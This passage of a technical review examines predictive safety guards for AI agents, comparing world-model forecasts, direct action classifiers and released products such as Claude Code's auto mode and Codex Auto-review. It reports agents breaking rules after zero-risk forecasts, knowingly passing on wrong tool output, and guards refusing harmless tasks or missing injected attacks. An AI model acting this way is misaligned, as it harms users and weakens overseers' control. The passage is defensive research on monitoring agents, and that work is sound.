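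Li, Wang and colleagues tested having agents predict the outcome of an irreversible step before taking it. In WebShop, checking out ends the task, so the agent first simulated the checkout with a world model and went ahead only if the model predicted success. Allowing up to two checks improved all seven agents, from 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 16 points for GPT-4-turbo. Allowing up to 50 often gave a smaller gain, because repeated checks changed the context for the agent's decisions. The comparison was with no check at all, so some of the improvement might have come simply from asking the agent to reconsider.

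The variety of the training data matters as well as the amount. When Li, Wang and colleagues replaced 4,000 science runs by GPT-4o with 1,000 runs from each of four agents, the replay ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four, rose from 0.49 to 0.81. A guard's world model should therefore also learn from careless and mistaken behavior. But ordinary recordings contain few serious accidents, and MobileWorld's results on unsafe runs showed that training on such recordings does not teach a model what counts as dangerous.

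Chen and colleagues trained their small version of SafePred to imitate a larger model's forecasts, which is a weaker form of training. A model trained this way can learn a great deal, but it also learns the larger model's mistakes, which a comparison with the real outcome would expose.

### Looking up facts before predicting

Real observations can give a model information that training cannot, such as what a particular database contains today. When Li, Wang and colleagues started the shop simulation from real search results, the replay ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. A guard could likewise run harmless queries before it forecasts an outcome, such as listing the guests called Jason before it judges an email to one of them.

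*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) builds a simulator in which the model is instructed not to guess from a description. The model must inspect the action, look up rules and examples reconstructed from real runs, and check what has already happened in the episode. It can test a proposed change before submitting it, and it must cite the evidence it used. It must also reproduce the real environment's errors and failures rather than assume that every call succeeds. The rules and examples come from past runs, so a guard would also need current observations to detect changes made since then.

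### Predicting only what changes

Most of a screen stays the same after a click, and much of what changes is unpredictable and irrelevant, so a world model that describes only the relevant changes has fewer chances to invent details. In the office study, when an image model received only the current screen and the action, the text it drew scored 0.31 out of 1 for how well it matched the real next screen. The score rose to 0.60 when the image model also received an untrained model's description of the change. The researchers also penalized descriptions that were much longer or shorter than the reference, because those tended to contain unsupported changes.

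These results concern the quality of predicted screens. They do not show that describing changes makes a guard better at recognizing danger. Describing only changes can also miss dangers that come from something that stays the same. For example, if an agent saves a confidential file in a folder that is already public, the only change is a new file, so the forecast may leave out who can read it.

### Warning the judge and expressing doubt

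None of the JANUS ablations removes the warning that the forecast may be vague or wrong, so the warning's effect is unknown. The warning is also the same for every forecast, so it doesn't help the judge distinguish a near-certain prediction, such as a menu opening after a click, from a guess about the contents of a guest list.

Forecasts would be more useful if they included *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that events rated 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Chen and colleagues list calibration as a limitation of guards like SafePred, since overly cautious forecasts restrict the agent and overly optimistic ones let harm through. SafePred's scores are in effect yes or no, so they give almost no information about uncertainty.

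SafeMCP's "critical" label is a partial solution because it helps only when the model detects the ambiguity. The model detected it in Emily's case but missed it in Jason's.

A guard could also query its world model with yes-or-no questions like those in Next-State-QA, such as whether a tap will complete a payment without further confirmation. For each important event, it would pass the probability of "yes" to the judging step instead of a written answer. The published scores give only the share of correct answers, so they do not show whether these probabilities would be reliable, especially for the rare events that matter most.

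## Whether decisions depend on what the prediction says

A forecast prevents harm only if it changes the guard's verdict on an action or what the agent does after reading the explanation. Zhao and colleagues ran live agents with and without predictions, then altered the feedback the agents received. Most of the alterations changed the explanation but not the verdict, so the results are better evidence of how agents respond to forecasts than of how guards use them.

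### Optional advice and compulsory checks

The live tests used HarnessAudit-Bench, with its office tasks and hidden permission rules, and the household scenarios of IS-Bench. Four models served as agents, and in the main tests each agent's own model also made the predictions. There were three settings:

- With no prediction, the agent acts under the environment's ordinary permissions.
- With optional prediction, the agent can ask a world model about a proposed action. It may ignore the answer, and nothing stops the action.
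- With compulsory checking, a world model assesses each eligible action before it runs. After a block, the agent reads the feedback and proposes something else, which the guard checks again.

The table gives the scores on HarnessAudit-Bench, where 100 is best for both safety adherence and task completion.

| Agent | Safety: no prediction | Safety: optional | Safety: compulsory | Completion: no prediction | Completion: optional | Completion: compulsory |
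|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Compulsory checking raised the safety scores of all four agents by between 2.7 and 10.1 points. Task completion did not fall for Gemini, but it fell by 8.4 points for GLM and by 4.7 points for GPT-5.6-Terra, whose safety score rose by 5.8. Optional prediction made Qwen and GLM less safe and hardly affected Gemini.

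Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen with two other models as its predictor, and measured a new baseline each time. The baseline doesn't use the predictor, but the three scores still varied (76.8, 77.4 and 78.8), so a difference of two points means little. Qwen's loss with optional prediction looks real, because it appeared with all three predictors and was larger with the two other models (5.9 and 4.8 points). Its gain from compulsory checking also appeared each time, but fell from 8.3 points with its own predictions to 2.7 and 3.7 with theirs.

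The household results are less favourable. The main measure here is the share of runs in which the agent finished the task and the benchmark confirmed it did so safely. Compulsory checking lowered this share for three agents and raised it for Gemini, from 20.4% to 33.0%.

Gemini's rise in safe successes as a percentage of scored runs may not be an improvement. The printed percentages correspond to 32 safe successes in 157 scored runs without prediction and 31 in 94 with compulsory checking. If the runs missing from the compulsory-checking condition were mostly failures, the gain disappears. Qwen's count went from 37 to 36 of 161. GLM's fell from 43 of 152 to 33 of 156, a drop that chance could explain.

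When prediction was optional, the agents seldom asked for a forecast in the household tasks. GLM asked in under 1% of runs and GPT-5.6-Terra never did. Terra's share of safe successes still fell from 27.5% to 22.0% in this setting. Because Terra received no forecasts, either offering the tool changed its behaviour or the results vary by several points from run to run.

In the office tasks, the agents consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their next action after 88% to 95% of consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was only 0% to 20%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reacting to a prediction is different from using it correctly. The high rate of change is hard to interpret without knowing how often agents revise an action when they have not consulted the model.

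### Changing the explanation and keeping the verdict

To find out whether the content of a forecast matters, Zhao and colleagues altered the feedback under compulsory checking on HarnessAudit-Bench. Their running example is an agent that is about to publish a report containing personal identifiers. Normal feedback names the forbidden disclosure and recommends removing the identifiers first. There were six altered conditions:

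| Condition | Feedback | Allow-or-block verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No explanation, rules, advice or risk score | Unchanged |
| Irrelevant | Readable text about something else, such as the folders in the workspace, with no advice or score | Unchanged |
| Corrupted | The original feedback with key words garbled | Unchanged |
| Filler | Uninformative text about as long as the original, with no advice or score | Unchanged |
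| Reversed | The opposite assessment and advice, with the score moved across the threshold | Reversed |
| Sandbox | What happened when the action ran in a copy of the environment | Based on the observed result |

The next table gives safety adherence followed by task completion for three of the agents.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
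| Normal feedback | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

With irrelevant text instead of normal feedback, Qwen scored 88.6 on safety, 3.5 points higher, and 71.9 on completion, 10.5 points lower. GLM's safety score also rose and its completion score also fell in the empty, irrelevant and corrupted conditions. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent can become safer without faithfully using the prediction.

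That is true of the agent, but in the irrelevant condition the guard still blocked the actions that the world model had judged risky. The agent just no longer received the reason for each block. Because the researchers altered the text after the world model had reached its verdict, the experiment cannot show whether the verdict depended on the forecast. The JANUS ablations address that question more directly. In them, the guard let more attacks through when its judging step had no forecast.

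The explanation also clearly helped agents finish their tasks. An agent told that the identifiers are the problem can remove them and publish the report, while one told only that it may not publish has to guess why and may drop the task. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) reports a similar effect for a system that checks the plans of household robots. The planner failed to complete 33.0% of the tasks it could have done safely when the checker rejected plans without explanation, compared with 20.2% when the checker explained its rejections.

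Gemini needed the text for safety as well. Its safety and completion scores both fell in the empty, irrelevant and corrupted conditions.

The reversed condition shows that a safety score can mean little on its own. The guard allowed the actions it considered risky and blocked the ones it considered safe, and safety scores went up. Most proposed actions look safe, so a reversed guard blocks most of them, and the few it allows may depend on earlier steps that never ran. Only violations lower the safety score, so an agent that does almost nothing still gets a high score. Gemini had a perfect safety score and a completion score of 4.7.

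Part of the 3.5-point rise with irrelevant text may have the same cause, since Qwen did less work in that condition too. Counting violations per completed task would help distinguish a safer agent from one that does less work. HarnessAudit-Bench's third measure, the validity of the agent's actions, does not help here. Qwen scored 88.6 on it with reversed predictions, slightly higher than with normal ones.

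The sandbox condition replaces the forecast with an observation, so it changes both the explanation and the verdict. This better evidence about single actions made almost no difference to safety for Qwen and GLM, and Qwen's completion score fell slightly. Violations continued, partly because an agent can later misuse the result of a harmless action. But compared with normal feedback, Gemini's safety score rose by 10.2 points and its completion score by 1.5, so inaccurate forecasts may have been its main problem.

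### Forecasts taken as permission

A forecast of no risk can also make an agent less careful. Zhao and colleagues present three cases from the optional setting in which an agent prepared an irreversible step, asked for a forecast, received a risk score of zero and then took the step unchanged.

In one run, an agent was about to file a formal compliance report. The forecast showed no personal data in the text, no unauthorized tool calls and no overreach in access. The agent filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a breach of a rule about access to neighbouring cases. In another run, an agent was handling an appeal to restore a video. After the forecast gave a risk score of zero, the agent wrote that "all conditions for the protocol are satisfied" and submitted the dispute, treating a risk estimate as proof that a list of procedural requirements had been met. The evaluator recorded a violation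 in that run as well.

In the third case, an agent published a statement after a zero-risk forecast without checking anything further, but it had verified the claims earlier and broke no rule. These are selected examples, so they do not show how common the behaviour is. The agents might also have gone ahead without any forecast.

False reassurance could still explain why optional prediction sometimes lowers safety. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky, and the agent's own checks catch 40 of them while the world model's forecasts catch 30. If the agent uses both and their misses are independent, four risky actions get through. If it skips its own checks whenever the forecast shows no risk, 20 get through, twice as many as with no forecasts at all, even though the forecasts are informative.

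Agents make some safety checks on their own, and they could stop making them if they rely on predictions. In a household task run without any prediction, an agent asked to clean an electric fan reasoned that it should switch the fan off first, and did.

Research on other tools shows that agents often accept wrong output. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with plausible errors planted in the output of three tools. The wrong content reached the agent's final answer in 68.0% of cases for web search, 40.1% for summaries written by another language model and 35.5% for a code executor. Even on questions that the models could answer correctly without a tool, they adopted false search results 56.4% of the time. In some reasoning traces, the agent questioned a result, stated the correct answer and then gave the user the wrong one.

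An agent can also mistake a narrow check for a general one. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should refrain from acting, the evidence for a claim was physically impossible because of the places involved. Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that compared only times, and reported that everything was in order. Similarly, when a world model checks a filing only for leaked personal data, the result doesn't rule out other defects.

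Greater capability may not fix this. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave agents a trained prediction model as a tool and found that they adopted its output wholesale, and that stronger agents did so even more than weaker ones.

Warnings make models somewhat less likely to adopt errors from tools. When Yang and colleagues instructed models to verify tool results, the models adopted fewer errors from all three tools tested and mostly stayed accurate when the results were correct. For web search, labeling a source as unreliable also reduced how often every model they tried adopted its errors. A guard could attach such a label to forecasts that depend on facts it was not given.

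### Agents with a perfect simulator

Poor forecasts could explain much of this, since an agent has good reason to ignore a bad predictor. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) ruled out that explanation in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* by letting agents try out actions in an exact copy of the environment, so every prediction was correct.

Nine models that read images attempted four tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding an object in a house, moving blocks with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Each model worked without a simulator, with one as an optional tool, and with an instruction to simulate before acting.

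| Agent | Episodes with a simulation, when optional | Success: no simulator | Success: optional | Success: compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
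| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

Optional access to a simulator lowered success for six of the nine models and raised it by one or two points for two others. Maverick simulated in nearly every episode, and its success fell the most. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use a simulator better.

The steep losses under compulsory simulation partly reflect the rules of the test. Episodes ended after 15 steps, and in the published procedure a simulation uses a step, as a real move does. Qian and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations in episodes of 14.4 steps, which left about two steps for acting. GPT-5-mini had fewer than four left, although it normally took seven to finish or give up. A guard that checks actions from outside does not use up the agent's steps, so these results are weak evidence about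 compulsory checking by a guard.

The setting where using the simulator is optional gives better evidence of misuse. Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o compare runs with and without the simulator and name the main reason for each change in outcome. It chose the same reason as a human in 49 of 60 cases. When access to the simulator made the outcome worse, agents often kept replanning without making progress, misread the simulated result or lost track of the goal. Success was lower in episodes with more simulations, though agents may simulate more when a task is hard.

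In a second set of tests, the models answered questions about pictures and could ask a video generator to show how a scene would look after a change. They mostly used it to confirm an answer they had already chosen. If that answer was wrong, the generator could produce a plausible picture of it and reinforce the mistake. This resembles the false reassurance in the guard experiments. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several rival possibilities and comparing them. For a guard, that would mean forecasting the outcomes of the proposed action and of an obvious alternative, such as making a backup first.

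The frozen lake is the task most like a guard's work, because a single step into a hole ends the episode. GPT-5 crossed safely in 77% of episodes without the simulator, 89% when it could choose to use it, and 91% when it had to use it. With no simulator but a requirement to write a prediction in words before each move, it crossed safely in 82%. These gains fit the idea that prediction helps most with irreversible steps, but there were only 64 episodes. Outcomes with the optional simulator differed from those without it in 16 episodes, but GPT-5 used the simulator in only 13, so at least three of the differences were due to chance.

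Training seems to help a little. After Qian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 531 examples of successful simulator use, its success on the frozen lake rose from 45% to 48%, but its accuracy on a set of picture questions it had not trained on fell from 54% to 53%.

### Guards with the power to block

Defenders of predictive guards can reply that these problems matter little when the guard can block actions. If the guard refuses to run a payment, the payment does not happen, even if the agent misunderstands why. The results on HarnessAudit-Bench support this reply. All four agents became safer when checking was compulsory, and the two that had become less safe with optional advice improved the most.

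The reply covers the blocked action but not the agent's next one. The agent may find a safe alternative, give up or try another risky step. *AgentGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard for programming agents, found that in 55 of 300 guarded runs, an intervention left harmless work unfinished.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, studied this reaction with a model that predicts whether an agent's run will fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it gave a failing run a higher score than a successful one 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. On a test of factual questions, undoing actions cut the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%. GLM-4.7 lost at most four percentage points under either method.

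The result depends on two rates. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, $r$ the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and $d$ the share of its successes that intervention spoils. The change in the success rate is

$$p\,r - (1 - p)\,d.$$

In a pilot with household tasks, $p$ was 0.89, $r$ was 0.12 and $d$ was 0.56. The gain was 0.107 − 0.062, or about 4.5 points. An agent that failed only half of its tasks would have lost 22 points with the same $r$ and $d$.

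Better prediction did little to prevent this loss. On the factual questions, Qwen3-8B succeeded 57% of the time alone, 51% with the trained predictor and 49% with equally frequent random interventions. More detailed explanations did not reliably help either. Compared with a generic warning, they raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

Vasudev and colleagues measured task success, not safety, and their system intervened whenever a task seemed likely to fail. A safety guard should intervene far less often. Their formula still applies when a guard interrupts work by mistake, and it explains why the same guard can lower one agent's score by eight points without lowering another's.

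A guard that can block actions still depends on its own reading of the forecast. In one household run with compulsory checking, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the pour and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch, so it proposed the same pour again. This time the world model's output acknowledged that the strip was still live but put the risk at 0.45, on the grounds that careful pouring would manage the hazard. That was below the threshold of 0.7, so the guard allowed the pour, and the run failed its safety check.

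## What prediction costs

The guard in the kettle case wrote two predictions about the same pour, and each one used tokens and made the agent wait. In published tests, agents with compulsory predictive guards used roughly two to six times as many tokens as agents with no guard. Most of these comparisons overstate how many tokens and how much delay prediction itself adds, because a guard that only classified actions would also add some of both.

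### Where the costs come from

A language model writes one token at a time, so longer outputs take more time. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, a 300-token prediction delays each action by three seconds. A one-token label adds almost no delay beyond the time needed to read the input.

The guard also has to read the run so far before each check. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a guard that rereads the whole history reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on, or about 1.28 million over 50 steps. A guard that reads only the last seven steps, the limit in SafePred's tests, reads about 329,000. Direct classifiers also have to read the history, but they can sometimes work with less of it. Anthropic's classifier, for example, leaves out tool outputs, which a world model usually needs. Providers often charge less for text that the model has recently processed,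 so rereading can cost less than it would at the full price per token.

Blocking an action leads to more checks. Zhao and colleagues require a new assessment for every revised action, even if the agent changed only an argument. If the guard blocks each proposal with probability $b$, the average number of checks per executed action is $1/(1-b)$, which is 1.1 when $b$ is 10% and 2 when it is 50%. The agent also has to write each revision, with the guard's feedback added to its context.

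SafePred can compare several candidate actions at each step, but it needs a separate prediction for each action. Chen and colleagues allowed only one candidate in their tests, so allowing more will take more computation than they reported.

Refusing safe tasks raises the average cost of each completed task. With SeerGuard, GPT-5.1 completed 65% of low-risk phone tasks instead of 92%. If refused runs cost as much as finished ones, the lower completion rate would make each completed task about 40% more expensive, even if the guard were free. Refused runs are usually shorter, so the real increase would be smaller, but the user still has to do the refused tasks some other way.

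### Measured tokens and delays

Chen and colleagues' figures are for OS-Harm, and their paper gives no unit for latency. Zhao and colleagues count the world model's requests, the repeated history and rules, and the agent's replanning.

| Source and test | Guard or setting | Mean tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, per task | No guard | 133,093 | 78.5 |
| | HarmonyGuard (no prediction) | 158,841 | 234.8 |
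| | SafePred | 248,082 | 232.6 |
| | SafePred, fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model | 223,647 | 212.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, per office task | No prediction | 134,711 | not given |
| | Optional prediction | 288,096 | not given |
| | Compulsory checking | 850,448 | not given |
| Zhao and colleagues, per household task | No prediction | 44,681 | not given |
| | Optional prediction | 45,675 | not given |
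| | Compulsory checking | 140,806 | not given |
| Yu and colleagues, per action checked | SeerGuard | about 3,400 | about 1.7 seconds |
| Yu and colleagues, per phone task | No guard | not given | 3.49 minutes |
| | SeerGuard | not given | 3.35 minutes |
| *DreamGuard*, per check | PolicyGuard (no prediction) | not given | 0.06–0.13 seconds |
| | GuardAgent (no prediction) | not given | 5.3–7.0 seconds |
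| | SafePred | not given | 7.3–19.4 seconds |
| | DreamGuard | not given | 0.02–0.03 seconds |

SafePred used 1.9 times as many tokens as were used with no guard, and took three times as long. HarmonyGuard, which gives advice but doesn't write a predicted outcome, is a fairer baseline. SafePred took as long as HarmonyGuard and used about 1.6 times as many tokens.

Those totals include the agent's own tokens, which makes the two guards' token use look more similar than it is. SafePred added about 115,000 tokens to the unguarded total, more than four times the roughly 26,000 that HarmonyGuard added. Much of the difference may be input, since SafePred's input includes more past steps. That would also help explain the equal latency, because models process input much faster than they generate output. The published totals don't separate input from output, so they don't show how many tokens the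 written predictions used.

SafePred's token use looks better when divided by the number of tasks the agent finished within the rules. For each such task, the agent used about 605,000 tokens with no guard, 691,000 with HarmonyGuard and 730,000 with SafePred, which is 6% more than with HarmonyGuard. The version of SafePred with the small fine-tuned model used 972,000, because the agent finished fewer tasks. A small model usually costs less per token, so this version could still cost the least.

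Zhao and colleagues found a much larger increase. Compulsory checking used 6.3 times as many tokens as no prediction on office tasks and 3.2 times as many on household tasks. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per million tokens, an average office task would cost 85 cents instead of 13. Their baseline has no guard, so these ratios include the tokens used to reread the context and revise blocked actions, which a direct classifier would also require. Optional prediction added only 2% to the token count on household tasks, where the agents seldom used it.

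Phone tasks were slightly shorter with SeerGuard, which Yu and colleagues attribute to it ending risky runs early. But 60% of the tasks in their benchmark were high-risk, and SeerGuard also refused some harmless ones. In ordinary use, few runs would end early. If the times Yu and colleagues measured on six tasks are typical, SeerGuard would add about 34 seconds to a run of three and a half minutes on a harmless task with 20 actions.

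The timings in *DreamGuard* suggest that generating long text causes most of the delay. GuardAgent uses a language model to turn safety requirements into checks that a computer can run, without predicting outcomes. On three of the four benchmarks, SafePred took only 14% to 21% longer than GuardAgent. PolicyGuard was more than 40 times faster than either. A direct classifier that reasons at length therefore loses most of its speed advantage over simulation.

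### Tracking risk without writing predictions

DreamGuard, published in August 2026, predicts an action's consequences without generating text. A language model with 4 billion parameters converts the instruction, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of 2,560 numbers. A small *recurrent network*, which updates a running summary at each step, then uses these lists to make the prediction. Because the summary has a fixed size, a check late in a long run takes no more computation than an early one.

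From the current summary and the proposed action, the network predicts the summary that would follow. It then estimates two risks: that this action will cause harm at once, and that the run is moving towards harm. For the second estimate, the training target depends on the number of steps $d$ before the first harmful action:

$$y = e^{-(d-1)/1.5}, \qquad d = 1, 2, 3.$$

The target is 1 at the harmful action and one step before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 at all earlier steps. The network therefore learns to give a moderate warning before the danger is obvious.

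These warnings can be noisy, so the guard averages them in two ways: over the whole run, with more weight on recent steps, and over a short window of the latest steps. It combines both averages with the immediate risk using a rule called noisy-or,

$$S = 1 - (1 - w_1 p_1)(1 - w_2 p_2)(1 - w_3 p_3),$$

where each $p$ is a risk score and each $w$ is a weight. If all the weights were 1, scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 would combine to 0.61, so several weak signs can add up to a strong one. The guard blocks an action when the immediate risk is high, and holds it when only the combined score is high.

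The researchers set the limits by recording the highest score in each of a set of safe runs and choosing a value that only a fixed share of those runs would exceed. They trained the network and set its limits on SafetyDrift, a benchmark of slowly developing risks, then used the same limits on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 96.4 |
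| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 74.9 |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 82.1 |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 82.9 |

The average check took 25 milliseconds, about 420 times faster than SafePred in the same tests. The false alarm rate was much higher on benchmarks other than SafetyDrift, and on AgentDojo the guard flagged almost three in ten safe runs. AgentDoG-1.5, which labels actions directly, caught the same share of unsafe runs on AgentDojo with fewer false alarms (19.6%). The SafetyDrift result may be imprecise, because both SafetyDrift shares in the table are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test included only a few dozen runs.

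In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard prevented harm in 35 of 48 unsafe cases, compared with 9 without a guard. The agent completed 47 of 52 harmless tasks with DreamGuard and 49 without it. The paper lists a target false alarm level of 60% for this test, far above what the completed tasks suggest. Limits set on one kind of run are therefore a poor guide to the false alarm rate on another, and a developer would need to recalibrate the guard for each new environment.

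Learning to predict helped the guard even though it writes nothing. Before training on risk labels, the network learned to predict the next observation from recorded runs. Without that stage, it flagged 92.0% of safe runs on ASSE-Security. In JANUS, training on forecasts also improved a judge that wrote none. Developers may therefore be able to get much of the benefit through training, without generating a forecast at every call.

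DreamGuard's checks are fast, but it can't explain why it stopped an action or suggest another. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, agents often finished less of their work when the guard gave no useful explanation. A developer could have a language model write an explanation only when DreamGuard blocks an action, which would keep most checks fast.

### Simulating only suspicious calls

A guard can also save money by giving every call a cheap direct label and simulating only the calls that the label marks as suspicious. If the label costs $c_L$, a simulation costs $c_S$, and the first stage sends on a share $f$ of calls, the average cost per call is

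$$c_L + f c_S.$$

The invented example below has 100,000 calls, of which 100 are dangerous. The first stage passes 10% of all calls to simulation, including 90 of the dangerous ones. Simulation flags 80% of the dangerous calls it receives and 5% of the safe ones. Simulating a call costs 20 times as much as labeling it.

| Design | Calls simulated | Dangerous calls stopped | Safe calls stopped | Relative cost |
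|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate every call | 100,000 | 80 | 4,995 | 100% |
| Label first, then simulate | 10,000 | 72 | 496 | 15% |

The two-stage guard uses about a seventh as much compute. It also stops a tenth as many safe calls, because it stops a call only if both stages judge it dangerous. But it never simulates the ten dangerous calls that the first stage lets through, so even a perfect world model and judging step could raise the number of dangerous calls stopped only from 72 to 90.

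The example also assumes that the missed calls are no different from the rest. They are likely to be the ones that look routine, such as upgrading a computer's system Python. Simulation is meant for these cases, so a two-stage guard may lose more of its benefit than in the example.

A developer can lower the first stage's threshold, which means running more simulations, or simulate every call that is hard to undo, whatever its label. The developer could also simulate a random sample of the calls that pass the first stage to estimate how much that stage misses.

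SeerGuard screens the user's instruction once, which takes about 750 tokens and half a second, and then checks every action, so a dangerous instruction that passes the screen can still be stopped later. With the Qwen3-VL agent, the screen alone reduced the share of high-risk tasks completed from 43% to 38%. Checking actions alone reduced it to 13%, the same as using both. The screen therefore prevented little harm in this test, though it can save the tokens and time of a run when it refuses an instruction.

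### Action classifiers in released products

In Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, both the one-token check and the reasoning that follows a flag give a label, and neither stage has to write a predicted outcome. The first stage has instructions to block when in doubt. The second stage's prompt differs only in the final instruction, so it can reuse nearly all of the first stage's processing. Anthropic reports these error rates:

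| | Ordinary calls blocked | Real unauthorized actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Reasoning removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through about 11% of the real unauthorized actions that the first stage had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it, so a better forecast of the damage would not have corrected the mistake. For instance, the classifier might take "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's history.

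Auto mode uses rules to decide many tool calls before the classifier runs. It allows read-only tools, and it allows edits to files inside the project because the user can review them later. This saves time but creates another group of actions that no model checks.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, or 81%. Among the actions that the rules passed to the classifier, it still missed 70%. The test varied how much each action could affect and how risky its setting was, so these figures do not describe ordinary use. As a second-hand account, they are weaker evidence than Anthropic's own figures, but they suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on the kind of request.

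Anthropic has since given the classifier more information. Auto mode now looks up which files have changed before a command that could discard unsaved work, and checks whether the destination is public before the agent uploads code. These lookups take little computation and return the real state of the system, which a world model would have to predict. Anthropic reports that after changes of this kind, the miss rate on attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier newly caught about half of those it had previously missed, though it now missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

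The classifier adds a small number of tokens to each call, and since August 2026 Anthropic has not charged Claude Code users on several subscription plans for them. False alarms still waste time. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer's team found a block in about 10% of its sessions. False alarms alone could produce that figure if they occurred in 0.4% of checked calls and a typical session had 26 such calls, although Anthropic presents the figure as evidence that the classifier is useful.

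OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar guard called Auto-review, which runs only when an action needs to leave the sandbox where the agent normally works. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. The guard reviewed 720 of them and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three. Reviewing every action would have required about 14 times as many checks.

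Auto-review's guard is a language model set to reason briefly. It weighs the user's intentions, the security rules and the likely impact of the action, then returns a decision with reasons. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* adds that the guard can approve a high-risk action if the user has given enough authorization. This is direct classification with some thought about consequences, since the guard does not have to write out a predicted outcome before deciding. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the guard can also look up missing facts with read-only checks, but rarely does. If a review takes too long, Codex tells the agent that the delay does not prove the action unsafe.

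The guard allowed 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. Trębacz and colleagues also tested it on synthetic cases, where it stopped 90.3% of actions that exceeded an agent's instructions and 99.3% of attacks through planted text. The figure for attacks falls to 90.2% when the test includes deletion and tampering, though the researchers often judged that the missed cases were not serious enough to block. These recall figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because the companies used different cases.

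An evaluation commissioned by Anthropic tested auto mode and Auto-review on the same 72 scenarios with planted instructions, running each ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without the guards, the rates were 0.09% on average for Claude and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because almost no attacks succeeded against Claude even without auto mode, most of the difference between the products came from the agents rather than the guards. Auto-review prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that succeeded without it. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

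Google has introduced a "user alignment critic" for Chrome's browsing agent, a separate model that vets the agent's actions. Google isolates the critic from untrusted content, much as Anthropic withholds tool outputs from its classifier. This vetting fits direct classification, and the isolation would make it hard for the critic to predict how a particular page will respond.
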